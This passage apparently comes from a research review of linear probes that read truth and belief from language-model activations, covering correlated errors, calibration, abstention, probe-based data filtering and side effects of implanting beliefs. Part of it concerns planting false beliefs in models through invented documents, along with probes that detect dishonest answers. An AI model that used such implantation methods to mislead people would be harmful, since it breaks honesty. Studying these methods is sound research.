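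| Correlation between readings | Accuracy of the majority of five | Equivalent number of independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 72% | 1 |

The three models' predictions had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, whereas independent errors would have given 64.9 percent. Adding voters soon stops helping. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones.

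Paraphrasing a statement gives more readings, but the model's mistaken beliefs will usually affect every paraphrase, so averaging can raise *r* but leaves *k* unchanged. The probes in the first table all score 74 percent. If their misreadings are independent, five readings would raise the score to 87 percent when *k* is 95 percent and to 79 percent when *k* is 80 percent, but would not change it when *k* is 74 percent.

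The misreadings are unlikely to be independent either. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) rephrased answers with openings such as "Simply put" and measured their activations along the directions that best separate right answers from wrong ones. The variance was 243 between versions of the same answer and 4,224 between right and wrong answers. This is good evidence that the probe does not depend on these phrases, but it also means that the extra readings are nearly the same as the first.

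Larger changes in wording can make the readings worse. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction that separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly on the original questions had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. Rewording can also make a model's own answers worse, and Faghih and colleagues found little benefit from voting over those answers. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3 percent of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with 75.1 percent by majority vote across wordings.

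### Calibration and abstaining

A user can also choose to rely on the probe only when it is confident. This requires scores that separate likely errors from likely correct classifications, and it is easier if the probe is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80 percent of the statements that a calibrated probe gives a probability of 0.8 are true. To measure calibration, researchers commonly group statements by probability, then average the gap between each group's mean probability and its share of true statements. Calibration alone doesn't make a probe useful, because a probe that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when half the statements are true.

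Simple probes seem to be well calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors of correctness on 600 examples per subject, and the linear ones were better calibrated than small neural networks, which overfitted. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained truth probes on factual statements and tested them on question answering. Their best-calibrated probe was a linear classifier whose scores they converted into probabilities with a fitted logistic curve. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally made the probes more accurate but sometimes worsened their calibration, possibly because the probes became overconfident.

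A probe that isn't accurate enough to use on every statement may still be accurate enough if it abstains on those near its threshold. For example, if a probe with 72 percent accuracy has normally distributed scores and equal-sized classes, it is right about 83 percent of the time on the half of statements farthest from its threshold, and 91 percent of the time on the farthest fifth.

Bao and colleagues tried a simple version with Llama-3.1-8B. The model wrote 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3 percent of these answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of all the answers, and 64.1 percent of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the probe kept 93 percent of the correct answers but rejected only about 35 percent of the wrong ones. Its rejections were more informative than its acceptances, since about 80 percent of the rejected answers were wrong. A stricter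 threshold would have removed more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to choose the threshold. The researcher sets a maximum error rate, measures the error rate among accepted cases at each threshold on labelled data, and adds a margin for sampling error. The researcher then picks the most permissive threshold at which this total stays within the maximum. The error guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies a calibration from one question set to another without refitting, and states that this carries no comparable guarantee.

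When a user has several independent readings, the size of the majority provides another measure of confidence. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵈ)

where *p* is the accuracy of one reading. At 72 percent, a 5–0 vote is right 99 percent of the time and a 4–1 vote 94 percent. A 3–2 vote is right only 72 percent of the time, no better than a single reading. Correlated errors make unanimous votes much less reliable than this.

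### Filtering training text by a model's own beliefs

Some uses tolerate many probe errors because the researcher can measure the final result directly. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used probes to choose training text meant to make models state fewer falsehoods. It had each model write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, then split the text into single claims. It used a linear probe on the model's activations to select which claims to keep, and another model to merge them into training documents. For comparison, it also selected claims by checking them against Wikipedia-based reference texts, and at random. Every method kept the same number of claims per document.

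The table shows the percentage of claims in Mistral-7B's later writing that the reference texts supported.

| Training data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Random claims | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Claims supported by the references | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Claims accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The probe's filter did best, although the references supported only 80 to 86 percent of the claims it kept for Mistral, and 64 to 86 percent across all three models tested. The study's explanation is that training a model on unfamiliar facts encourages it to make claims it can't support, while training it on what it already believes does not.

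The results do not establish that the probe read beliefs. Its training labels came from the references, so it learned to predict whether a text supported a claim. The claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be shorter and vaguer, such as "Raumer published books", and a model trained on vague claims may make fewer errors because it says less. Mistral's biographies shrank from an average of 63 claims to about 11, and it declined to write 29 percent of them. Using the same number of claims in each document controls for the amount of training text but not for vagueness. On short trivia questions, which are harder to answer vaguely, filtering with the probe did slightly worse than filtering with the reference texts.

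This uncertainty matters little to someone who only wants more accurate writing, because they can measure the trained model's accuracy to check whether the filter worked. The method also depends on the model's knowledge. The probe for Llama-2's reference biographies rejected every claim, which left nothing to train on.

### Measuring altered beliefs with a fixed probe

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to measure side effects of implanting beliefs. Researchers often implant a belief by training a finished chat model on invented documents. Nutter and colleagues found that this also made models treat unrelated made-up people, companies and objects as real. They proposed "grafting", which means training an earlier version of the model on the documents and then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished model.

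They fitted logistic regression probes to the unaltered model's activations on 1,600 statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. When they held out each of the four datasets in turn, the average AUROC on the held-out dataset was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B, and the lowest single results were 0.615 and 0.846. They then froze the probes and applied them to the altered models, using statements such as "Harry Potter exists in the real world" and "Harry Potter is fictional". Half of the statements affirmed that something was real and half denied it, so a general tendency to classify statements as true would cancel out.

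The probes were less accurate on these statements than on the original datasets. In the unaltered models, they separated real from unreal things with an AUROC of 0.84, or about 76 percent accuracy if the scores are normally distributed. That is too low to tell whether a model believes a particular company is real, but it may be enough to compare averages over dozens of things. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average probabilities that things are real. The output figures come from questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?", asked about a subset of the same things.

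| Measure | Unaltered model | Grafting | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, real things | 76% | 67% | 60% |
| Probe, made-up things | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| Output, real things | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Output, made-up things | 6% | 23% | 60% |

Grafting appears to do less damage by both measures, but the measures differ on what the damage is. Made-up things became more believable in the model's output, while in the probe's readout real things became less believable and made-up ones hardly changed. The probe was also poorly calibrated on these statements, since it gave made-up things a 45 percent chance of being real even in the unaltered model.

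Nutter and colleagues checked whether the frozen probe still worked on the altered models by rescoring it on ordinary factual statements, which the invented documents should not have affected. In one prompt format, the AUROC for Qwen was 0.978 in the unaltered model, 0.949 after grafting and 0.899 after the usual method. The probe therefore lost the most accuracy in the models where the gap between real and made-up things shrank most. That loss could explain a large part of the apparent change in belief, much as shared error rates distorted Fiedler's comparison of two models.
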